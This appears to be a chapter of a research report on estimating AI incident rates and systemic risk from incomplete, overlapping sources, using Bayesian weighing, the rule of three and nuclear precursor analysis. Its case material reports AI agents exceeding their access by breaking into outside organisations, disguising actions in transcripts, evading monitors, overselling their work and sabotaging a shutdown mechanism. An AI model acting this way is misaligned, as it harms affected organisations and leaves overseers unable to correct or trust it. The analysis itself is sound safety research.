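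A reporting rate for one kind of problem may not apply to another. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) estimated reporting rates by neighbourhood during storms. Its results were similar from one storm to the next but only weakly related to those of Liu and colleagues, who used different data and a different method.

The correction is also easy to get backwards. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which proposes a fairer way to handle New York complaints, cites the repeat-report method but calculates the reporting probability as the share of complaints that are not duplicates. By that formula, the probability is 20% in a neighbourhood where five people report every fallen tree, and 100% in one where each known fallen tree has a single report. Residents of the first neighbourhood are clearly more likely to report a fallen tree, so the correction would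 increase the bias it is meant to remove.

For AI, the method would work best for faults that many people encounter separately, such as a bug in a coding agent. Liu and colleagues suggest bug reports on GitHub as one use. The method fails for news articles because journalists copy one another. The version of the AIID that Russo and colleagues used averaged 4.7 reports per incident. If those reports were independent and every incident attracted them at the same rate, only about 1% of incidents would be missing. That figure is implausible given the cases from Kosovo that editors found only after a special search.

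The method also doesn't work for most private harms. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, that person is often the only witness, so there will be at most one report. The lack of repeat reports therefore doesn't indicate how many other users had the same experience and didn't report it.

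## Combining sources that disagree or depend on each other

News outlets republish and summarise one another's reporting, so the number of articles about an event is a poor guide to how strong the evidence for it is. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, by Ghaffary for Bloomberg in October 2026, reported on the misdirected government forms and the false murder tip. NDTV Profit carried a syndicated version of the article and The Insider summarised it in Russian, so all three articles rest on the same reporting.

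The article reports claims from several organizations. Anthropic described what its models did. The Philadelphia police and the State Department had their own records of what reached them, so their statements add evidence. The White House announced that the activity had stopped, but it was repeating what Anthropic had told it, so the two count as one source on that point.

Triangulation means testing one conclusion with sources whose likely errors differ. An analyst can do this in four steps:

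1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could count against it.
2. Work out what each source would show if the claim were true and if it were false.
3. Trace each source to its origin, to find any that share one.
4. Weigh the evidence that remains.

One claim is that AI agents broke into outside systems more often in the summer of 2026 than in the spring. The main rival explanation is that companies only searched harder for break-ins.

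| Evidence | If break-ins became more frequent | If companies only searched harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disclosures | Rises | Rises |
| Dates of the events disclosed | Mostly in the summer | Spread over earlier months too |
| Break-ins per comparable test run | Rise | Stay flat |
| Break-ins that victims detect themselves | Rise | Stay flat |

The number of disclosures attracts the headlines, but it would rise under either explanation, so it can't help an analyst choose between them.

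### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for the last step. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

**likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false**

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a new coding agent has deleted a customer's database. Someone then posts on social media that it has. If the claim is true, there was a 60% chance of such a post. If it is false, there was a 20% chance that someone would post a fake or mistaken account. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%.

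Ten news sites now repeat the post. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so once the analyst has seen the post, each article has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 25%. An analyst who mistakenly treated the articles as ten separate accounts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the original odds by 3 ten times and get 6,561 to 1, which is near certainty.

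An eleventh journalist asks the customer for the agent's logs before publishing. If she would publish 80% of true stories and 20% of false ones, her article has a ratio of 4 even though the post prompted it. The odds become 4 to 3, or 57%. The general rule is therefore:

**combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first source × ratio for the second source, given the first**

An analyst can multiply the sources' likelihood ratios only if the sources are independent given the claim, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, one source's account would not help us predict the other's. Two honest witnesses will usually agree because they saw the same event, and their agreement is useful, but not if they would have agreed even if the event had never happened, for example because one of them told the other about it.

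The same arithmetic applies when a company reports no break-ins. Suppose a company searches its logs with a method that catches 80% of break-ins and finds none. The chance of that result is 20% if there was one break-in and 100% if there were none, so the ratio is 0.2 and the odds of a break-in fall by a factor of five. A company that hasn't searched would report nothing in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and its silence barely changes the odds.

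Some company statements also deserve more weight than others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins as mainly an operational failure, which a company might say whether or not its models were at fault. Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* deserves more weight because it adds that operational issues were not the whole explanation, which a company would be unlikely to say if its models had behaved well.

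### The break-ins of 2026

The public learned of the recent break-ins only through independent research and through disclosures by developers, breached companies and government testers, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The table shows who disclosed each case and who else could have checked it.

| What happened | Event date | Became public | Who disclosed it | Who else could check it |
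|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July | METR and Redwood Research |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic | The organisations and METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a fourth | January 2026 | September | Anthropic | METR |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | At least a month before OpenAI told the government | September | OpenAI, by email to the government | The Australian government |
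| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | Summer 2026 | Nearly two months later | Google, after a newspaper asked | The companies and the outside laboratory that ran the test |

Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting until its internal investigation was complete.

The break-in at Hugging Face has the strongest evidence because two organisations noticed it separately. Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own servers, while OpenAI (2026) reports that its security team found unusual activity inside the company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were responsible. Because the two companies had different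 logs and neither started from the other's findings, a mistake by one is unlikely to explain both detections.

The investigations that followed are less independent of each other. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that they took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

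OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues did not see it beforehand or check its claims, but it drew partly on their work. Where the two reports agree, they may therefore be repeating one analysis of the same transcripts.

The transcripts are not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Hugging Face's records can help check for this because they were made on a different company's computers. IST reports that on 27 July Hugging Face published a timeline of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI was contributing to Hugging Face's investigation by then, so the original announcement of 16 July is a more independent source, though a less detailed one.

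The evidence about what happened is also stronger than the evidence about why it happened. The outside investigators did not cover the earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

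### How one disclosure uncovered older events

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office dates another to June.

In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that these included a record of the January break-in. The oldest known incident was therefore among the last to become public.

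Counting the five incidents involving OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gives two very different pictures:

| | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By date of disclosure | 0 | 5 |
| By date of event | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |

The uncertainty in the second row comes from one Anthropic incident whose month is unclear. Even if the Medicare and Google cases both happened after June, the events would be split about evenly between the two periods, while all seven disclosures would fall in the second. A chart by disclosure date would show a sudden surge caused mostly by increased searching. The reporting probability in the formula for expected reports rose sharply within a few days in July.

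The danger may still have changed. IST notes that, by OpenAI's account, earlier models met the same obstacle in the company's test environment and gave up. That is some evidence that newer models are more capable or more persistent, although OpenAI is the only source for it. The behaviour also took time to develop. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced it back to May, more than two months before the break-in.

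Anthropic's history is harder to interpret because it has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, but its earliest known break-in came 11 months later. Older models may have been less able to attack real systems, or Anthropic may have run fewer early tests with an open connection. Breaking down the 141,006 runs in its first search by month would help distinguish between these explanations.

Victims' own detections of break-ins would be a useful check, because they don't depend on how hard developers search. But such detections are rare. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, while the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. If most victims miss these attacks, a steady number of detections would be weak evidence that attacks were not increasing.

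### Shared contractors and shared conditions

All four Anthropic incidents happened in test environments built by one contractor, Irregular, where a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Although the incidents were real, they are not four independent signs that AI developers in general are losing control of their agents.

A shared supplier can make it much more likely that many developers have the same error at once. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of making this kind of error in a given year. Four or more would make it in the same year about 1% of the time. If all ten instead rely on one contractor that has a 10% chance of making the error, all ten would be affected in 10% of years. A cluster of cases is therefore only weak evidence of a change in the models until an analyst has ruled out a shared cause.

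Google's three break-ins also happened during an outside laboratory's test. Before using them to confirm Anthropic's experience, an analyst should find out who built the test environment and whether it had the same fault. If it did, the two companies' cases would be stronger evidence of a weakness in outsourced testing than of a tendency shared by Claude and Gemini.

IST asks whether the similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a coincidence or a sign that both companies' models have crossed a capability threshold. In every case IST examined, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. So similar testing practices could have produced similar incidents even if the models had different weaknesses.

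However, IST looked only at cases in which something went wrong. A model can't attack an outside company without a route to the internet, so that condition was bound to appear in every case. To learn how much the conditions matter, an analyst also needs tests that had the same conditions but no incident. AISI's hacking challenge provides some. In 112 of its 122 runs there was no unsanctioned action online, so the conditions don't make such actions inevitable.

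Sources can also disagree because one has copied an old or differently defined figure from the other. For example, IST gives 17 unsanctioned actions in the AISI tests and AISI gives 19, possibly because of a revision or a different way of counting. AISI's figure is better because IST had no separate record. The number of affected runs is ten either way.

Relying heavily on one company's disclosures can also distort comparisons between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, so each company's total mainly reflects how much it publishes.

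### Comparing a session rate with a count of posts

Sources that measure different parts of the reporting process can sometimes be combined to estimate a missing quantity. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the coding sessions in *SWE-chat*, and severe overselling in a similar share. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents on X over five months. Rearranging the formula for expected reports gives:

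**reporting probability = reports ÷ (exposure × harm per exposure)**

This treats a severe case as a harm, although many such cases hurt nobody. The number of coding sessions is also unknown. If there were 10 million, a rate of 2% would mean that about 200,000 contained a severe case of one of the two behaviours. Dividing 698 by 200,000 gives a reporting probability of about 0.35%, or roughly one case in 290.

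Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Severe cases | Incidents on X | Implied reporting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million sessions, 2% severe | 200,000 | 698 | 0.35% |
| 100 million sessions | 2 million | 698 | 0.035% |
| 0.1% severe, as for overselling in Transluce's own sessions | 10,000 | 698 | 7% |
| Half the incidents on X are false hits | 200,000 | 349 | 0.17% |

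The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. Mengesha and colleagues recommend making no estimate when that ratio exceeds 100, and their advice applies here.

The definitions don't match either. Suppose a coding agent falsely claims that a human reviewer approved its work, and its user never finds out. Transluce could count this as severe overselling, but the user would have nothing to post. If an ordinary chatbot deceived someone about a minor matter and the user shared a screenshot, Shaffer Shane and colleagues could include the case, but Transluce would not, because it studied only coding agents. Transluce's severe category also requires blatant conduct or serious consequences, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues include minor misbehaviour. The 698 incidents are therefore not a subset of the 200,000 cases, which they would have to be to give a true reporting probability.

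The two studies may also share some errors. They used different data, but both relied on Claude Opus models to judge transcripts. If these models tend to mislabel confusion as deception, both results could be too high, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

The calculation can still show whether the results contradict each other. A count as low as 698 incidents in five months is compatible with severe misbehaviour in one session in 50 if only a few users in every thousand post about it.

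To measure the reporting probability directly, researchers could start with cases that meet a single definition, such as the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, and search for public posts about each one. There are fewer than 100 of these cases, so if the reporting probability were 0.35%, they would probably find no posts. Finding posts about five cases would suggest that the true figure for these developers was several per cent. Estimating a probability as low as 0.35% with any precision would require several thousand severe cases.

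### Grading confidence

One incident can support several claims, and the evidence for them may differ greatly in strength. Analysts should therefore grade each claim separately. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

| Confidence | What the evidence looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Sources with separate records agree | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| High | One source with good records admits something against its interest, and outsiders have access to check | Claude models broke into four organisations |
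| Moderate | The evidence favours the claim but rests on one interested source or leaves a plausible alternative | OpenAI's newer models are more likely than its older ones to break out of a test |
| Low | The evidence would look much the same if the claim were false | Break-ins became more frequent in summer 2026 |

Low confidence in a claim doesn't mean the claim is probably false. Break-ins may well have become more frequent in the summer, but counts of disclosures can't establish that.

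A claim moves up the scale when someone confirms it from a separate record. For example, logs from the organisations Claude attacked would add more support than a second reading of Anthropic's transcripts. A claim also moves up if it passes a test it could have failed. If developers published monthly figures showing that break-ins per comparable test run rose throughout 2026, the claim about the summer would deserve at least moderate confidence.

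Confidence in a claim should fall if apparently separate sources share an origin, or if a rival explanation predicts the same evidence. Contradictory records can lower it further. Anthropic has stated that neither it nor Irregular knew about the configuration error before the July search. In its letter, Rep. Casar's office asks whether anyone at either company noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and complains that Anthropic's earlier reply didn't address the question. For now, the claim that nobody knew depends on Anthropic's own statement and deserves moderate confidence at most. A single internal alert from June could disprove it. Finding no alert would strengthen the claim only if the companies had kept the network logs and somebody had searched them.

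## Inferring systemic risk from recorded incidents

Confirming that an incident happened does not establish whether it points to a danger for a whole society. Harm can reach that scale in three ways. In accumulation, many small harms add up. In a cascade, one fault hits many organisations at once or spreads from one system to the next. In a catastrophe, a single event does enormous damage. These leave very different traces in incident records, and accumulation may leave almost none.

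### Small harms that add up

Suppose a benefits office's chatbot gives wrong advice to one in 50 of its five million users, and each of those 100,000 people loses €40. The total loss is €4 million, but no one has lost enough to prompt a news story or a lawsuit. An incident database would have one entry if somebody noticed the pattern, and otherwise none.

Sampling can reveal risks that incident reports miss, if researchers know what to look for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, IST, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files that found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of them. A vulnerable file harms nobody until an attacker exploits it, perhaps years later, and reports of the attack may not mention AI. A sample of files can show a growing risk before any breach occurs. But the 12% figure doesn't show that AI has made software less secure,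 because that would require a comparable figure for code written by people.

Some harms happen too gradually to have a date. Suppose AI summaries of the news cause a local newspaper to lose 2% of its remaining online readers each month. After three years it has lost just over half of them and laid off most of its reporters, and nobody covers the town council any more. No single month contains an event that an AIID editor could record. Company filings are unlikely to fill the gap, since companies had disclosed the relevant risk for only 2% of recorded harms to social systems.

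Economic and social statistics can show such a decline. An analyst could track newsroom jobs and advertising revenue, and use surveys to find out where people get their news and how much they know about local politics. It is harder to work out how much of the decline AI caused. If newspapers that depend on search engines lost 30% of their journalists while those that depend on subscribers lost 10%, AI summaries might explain the 20-point difference. This explanation assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which an analyst could check by comparing them in the years before the summaries appeared.

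Damage to public knowledge can build up in a similar way. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how the Russian network Pravda got pro-Kremlin narratives into several AI models, which then repeated them as fact. One false answer to one user hardly counts as an incident. To measure the overall effect, researchers could ask the same chatbots the same questions every month and survey the public about the same topics.

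Power can also become concentrated through hundreds of lawful, routine contracts. A government that can't switch AI suppliers has little bargaining power and is badly exposed if its supplier fails. Procurement records would show what share of a government's AI spending goes to its largest supplier and how often agencies switch suppliers, but an incident database would show neither.

### Finding a shared cause

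When many organisations rely on the same model, one flaw can cause incidents that look unrelated. Analysts can look for such a flaw by regrouping the incidents. In this invented example, a database records 12 incidents in a month, each at a different organisation:

| Incidents grouped by | Largest group |
|---|---|
| Organisation | 1 of 12 |
| Sector | 4 of 12, in health care |
| Underlying model | 9 of 12, using Model A |
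| Model version | 8 of 12, using Model A's latest update |

Whether nine incidents is suspicious depends on how widely people use Model A. If it handles 75% of all use, we would expect nine. If it handles 30%, we would expect three or four, and nine or more would occur by chance only about once in 600 months. But an analyst who tries enough ways of grouping incidents will eventually find a striking pattern by luck, so the next month's incidents provide a fairer test.

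Regrouping works only if the records identify the model and its supplier, and many don't. A hospital may know that a patient was harmed, its software vendor may know which model the product uses, and only the developer may know that the model changed the day before. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain like this, and cite aviation as an industry that collects reports from many parties. One study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7%.

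Incidents can share a cause other than a model, such as a contractor. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had different victims, but all began in one outside contractor's test environment, so only grouping them by contractor would link them.

One organisation's failure can also affect everyone who depends on it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which the AI coding tool Kiro set out to delete and recreate a computing environment and caused a 13-hour outage. They caution that the full details are not public. To judge whether such an outage is a systemic event, an analyst needs to know how many businesses lost service and whether they had an alternative, and a database entry that names only AWS and Kiro doesn't include that information.

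### When no single system is at fault

Some cascades happen when several systems react to one another. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of Germany's fuel market, where prices rose as pricing algorithms responded to each other without explicit agreement between sellers.

Two petrol stations might each sell 1,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 each. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other takes a day to respond, the first might sell 1,500 litres at a profit of 8 cents and earn €120. If the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells 1,000 litres and earns €80. A pricing program that learns from experience will soon stop cutting prices if its competitor matches them this quickly.

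Neither pricing program has malfunctioned, and nobody has told them to cooperate. If fuel prices rise by one cent a litre, a driver who buys 1,000 litres a year pays an extra €10 and probably never notices. For 40 million such drivers, the total is €400 million a year. An investigator would learn little by inspecting either program alone, but could compare profit margins in towns where all the stations use pricing software with margins in towns where only one does.

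An incident form with space for only one system and one event is poorly suited to incidents that involve several. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act for assuming that each incident involves one system and one event. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into tasks that looked harmless separately, so a reviewer who judged each task by itself might have found nothing to report.

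The article is an opinion piece, and its examples are better evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of how common it is. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes, but those systems were not language-model agents. The examples with language models come only from simulations, in which the models used up shared fisheries, pastures and water supplies too quickly.

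### What zero catastrophes can show

For catastrophes, the analyst's problem is usually that there are no incidents to count. Suppose AI agents have completed one million sessions without a catastrophe. A short derivation gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record:

1. If each session has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n.
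2. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so n × p is about 3.

**95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Under the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, one million sessions without a catastrophe give an upper bound of three catastrophes per million sessions. If people then run one billion sessions a year, there could still be up to 3,000 catastrophes a year within that bound. The true rate could also be zero, so this is not a forecast. Lowering the bound to one catastrophe a year at that level of use would require three billion sessions without a catastrophe.

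The number 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains that the calculation also works for other confidence levels; at 99%, for example, the bound is about 4.6 ÷ n.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an analyst would notice only one catastrophe in ten, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to 30 ÷ n. Such a low detection rate is unlikely for a disaster that everyone can see, but quite possible for its early stages, such as an agent quietly copying itself to another company's servers.

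The sessions must also be independent. If the million sessions came from 100 companies, and the danger depends on how a company sets up its agents, the analyst has tested only 100 setups, and the bound is 3% of setups. The record also doesn't cover new conditions. A million sessions of editing spreadsheets are little evidence that agents can safely control a power grid.

When a catastrophe would affect a whole society, it may be more natural to count years than sessions. If we treat years as independent and equally risky, three years without a catastrophe would give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the annual probability. This figure comes from solving the equation in step 2 exactly, because the approximation is inaccurate with so few observations. The historical record alone therefore can't settle the argument between people who consider an AI catastrophe likely and those who consider it very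 unlikely.

Drug regulators use the rule of three to set an upper bound on the frequency of side effects that never appeared in clinical trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against calculating these frequencies from voluntary reports. After a trial of 300 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% (3/300) for an unobserved side effect, even if it affects only one person in 100,000. The bound is this high because the trial was small, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the true frequency.

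### How nuclear regulators use lesser events

Severe reactor accidents are also too rare for nuclear regulators to estimate the risk by counting them, so regulators study precursors, which are lesser events that share part of the causal path to a much worse one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Analysts locate an event's failures in a model of possible accident sequences and calculate the probability that the event would have ended in severe damage to the reactor core (NRC, 1999).

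Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply, and the core will be damaged only if two backup generators and an emergency pump also fail. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If one generator is already broken, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The same power cut is then a hundred times more likely to damage the core, even if nobody is hurt in either case.

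According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event generally counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. When equipment was broken for a while without causing an accident, analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that time.

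*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how NRC staff screened out 141 of the 165 event reports for 2024 and analysed the other 24. Nine of these were precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection finding that had no event report. At one plant, an operator closed the wrong valve while the other half of the cooling system was out for maintenance. Another operator action restored the system four minutes later, and the event wasn't classed as a precursor. A leaking gasket on a backup generator at another plant was, because the fault lasted 195 days.

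Even this method depends on the definition of a precursor. The probability threshold for events of this kind is higher at some plants than at others. A loss of outside power at the South Texas nuclear plant, with a four-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, therefore counted as a precursor, while a transformer fire at Waterford with a six-in-a-million chance did not.

The NRC can calculate these probabilities because engineers know which safeguards prevent a power cut from damaging the core, and how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. The agent in AISI's tests, for example, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. For that to cause a catastrophe, a maintainer would have to accept the code, it would have to spread widely before anyone noticed, and it would have to disable something critical. If we guess 5%, 10% and 1% for these steps, the probability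 of a catastrophe is one in 20,000. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the probability could be from one in 20 to one in 20 million.

That range can't be used to rank incidents, but listing the steps shows which safeguard worked. In AISI's case it was the maintainer, who refused the code. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, no maintainer reviewed the code. IST describes how Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a public software repository during a hacking exercise and uploaded a package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. An analyst should also check whether the safeguards are independent. If maintainers start using AI reviewers built on the same model as the attacking agent, a weakness in that model could make both the agent and the reviewer fail.

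### Do minor events predict major ones?

People often take a large number of minor accidents as a sign that a major one is coming. The idea goes back to the safety pioneer Herbert Heinrich, who used insurance data in the 1930s. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* gives his ratio as 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major one, usually drawn as a pyramid. A later version has 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses and 10 minor injuries for every major injury.

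Heinrich's ratio would predict about two major events for the 698 agent incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X, and the later version would predict about one. Finding none would be unsurprising under either ratio, so the absence of a catastrophe neither supports nor refutes the pyramid. There is also no reason to expect AI agents to follow ratios from factories.

Even for workplace injuries, the evidence is mixed. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) note that researchers have struggled to replicate Heinrich's findings, partly because they can't get his data and don't know whether it came from one workplace or a whole industry. Using US mining records, Moore and colleagues found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, describes a similar result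 from an earlier government study, but Yorio led that study and co-wrote the 2020 paper, so the two aren't fully independent.

Minor and major accidents at a mine may share causes, such as poor maintenance or tired workers. When they don't, the number of minor accidents can be a misleading guide to the risk of major ones. Giving miners better gloves will reduce cut fingers, but the roof will be just as likely to collapse. Similarly, if a developer made its coding agent ask for confirmation before deleting files, reports of lost files would fall sharply, but the agent might be just as likely to attack another company's servers.

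The agent data also form a pyramid, with fewer incidents at each higher score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. These scores mainly rate the strength of the evidence that an agent was scheming, and harm is scored separately. An agent that wiped a company's database by mistake could score lower than one that told an elaborate but harmless lie. The absence of a 9 therefore doesn't show that no incident was catastrophic.

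### When a few events carry most of the risk

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Nuclear precursors show a similar pattern. Hunter reports that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk from all of them. An analyst who missed those two would have recorded 97% of the precursors but only about 35% of the risk.

The longer record is even more uneven. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 exceeded the one-in-a-million threshold, and three, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, exceeded one in ten. Those three must account for at least 30% of the summed probability of all 63,005.

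Sample averages are unreliable when rare incidents cause most of the losses. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 agent incidents cost $1,000 and the other one costs $1 billion. The true average is about $1 million. A random sample of 698 incidents has about a 50% chance of containing no billion-dollar case, and its average would then be $1,000. With one billion-dollar case, the sample average would be about $1.4 million, although the underlying risk would be the same.

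A fall in average severity from one year to the next may mean only that no rare, severe incident happened in the second year. An analyst should report the largest losses separately and ask what limits the damage in the worst case. For an AI agent, that limit depends heavily on what its owner has allowed it to control.

### Two readings of the minor agent incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident among their 698 cases, and most of the harms were minor or easy to repair. If we treat the cases as a random sample, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one catastrophe per 233 incidents. But the public would probably have heard about a catastrophe even if nobody had posted about it on X, so we can also count the incidents that X missed as non-catastrophic. If X captured only one incident in 290, for example, the bound would fall to about one in 67,000.

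Either way, seeing zero catastrophes in five months is consistent with an expected number of up to three in the next five, provided use and conditions stay the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect conditions to change, because people are giving agents more access to infrastructure and money.

In one recorded incident, a Gemini agent that was allowed only to make plans reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. In another, an operator revoked an agent's access to the messaging service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. If agents behaved like this while running a power station, the harm could be far greater, even if they did so no more often than now.

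Most of these cases could also be ordinary software errors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that this may better explain their more severe cases. In one, someone asked an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund worth millions for a tiny amount of tokens and tricked it into sending about $270,000 worth, and the token's price fell by 60%. The transfer served no obvious hidden goal. Software was also deleting the wrong files long before language models existed, and companies learned to keep backups.

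Ordinary errors can cause catastrophes. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. An agent that misunderstands an instruction in a power station's control room could do as much damage as one that ignores it on purpose. The two failures need different remedies, however, because improving an agent's understanding of instructions would not prevent deliberate disobedience.

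Repeating an incident with clearer instructions can help show whether the model misunderstood its original ones. In experiments by the research group Palisade, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged the mechanism less often but didn't stop. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the behaviour in that test.

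Developers' logs could also help test whether the incidents are honest mistakes. If they are, agents should sometimes stop too early or use less access than they need, as well as doing too much. Posts on X can't show this, because users rarely share screenshots of overly cautious agents. If the logs showed that agents almost always err towards more access, random error would be a poor explanation, but training that rewards finished tasks could still produce this bias without any intention to deceive.

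Evidence of concealment would support reading the incidents as a warning, especially if an agent altered records that would have exposed it. An agent's actions are better evidence here than its stated reasons, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend tracking whether the share of incidents that look strategic rises as models improve. That share would also rise if errors became less frequent while the number of strategic cases stayed the same, so analysts should track both errors and strategic cases per session.

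### A warning scale for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale for cases like these. They borrow a method from intelligence agencies that separates indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying, from indications, which are documented cases of them. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal the training didn't intend, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The evidence determines a level from 0 to 5:

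| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
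| 5, emergency | Control measures fail, with harm at scale |

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the level. In August, IST placed the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2, because all of them affected real systems and involved unauthorised acquisition of resources.

IST's own analysis could support a higher level. IST finds two indicators in the Hugging Face case, enough to meet one criterion for Level 3, and three in AISI's most serious case, enough to meet one for Level 4. It is unclear from the published criteria how many a case must meet. An analyst who requires all the Level 4 criteria would rule out that level for AISI's case, since AISI found no resulting harm. An analyst who stresses that every case began as an evaluation could argue for Level 1. Analysts who agree on all the facts could therefore choose levels as far apart as 1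 and 4.

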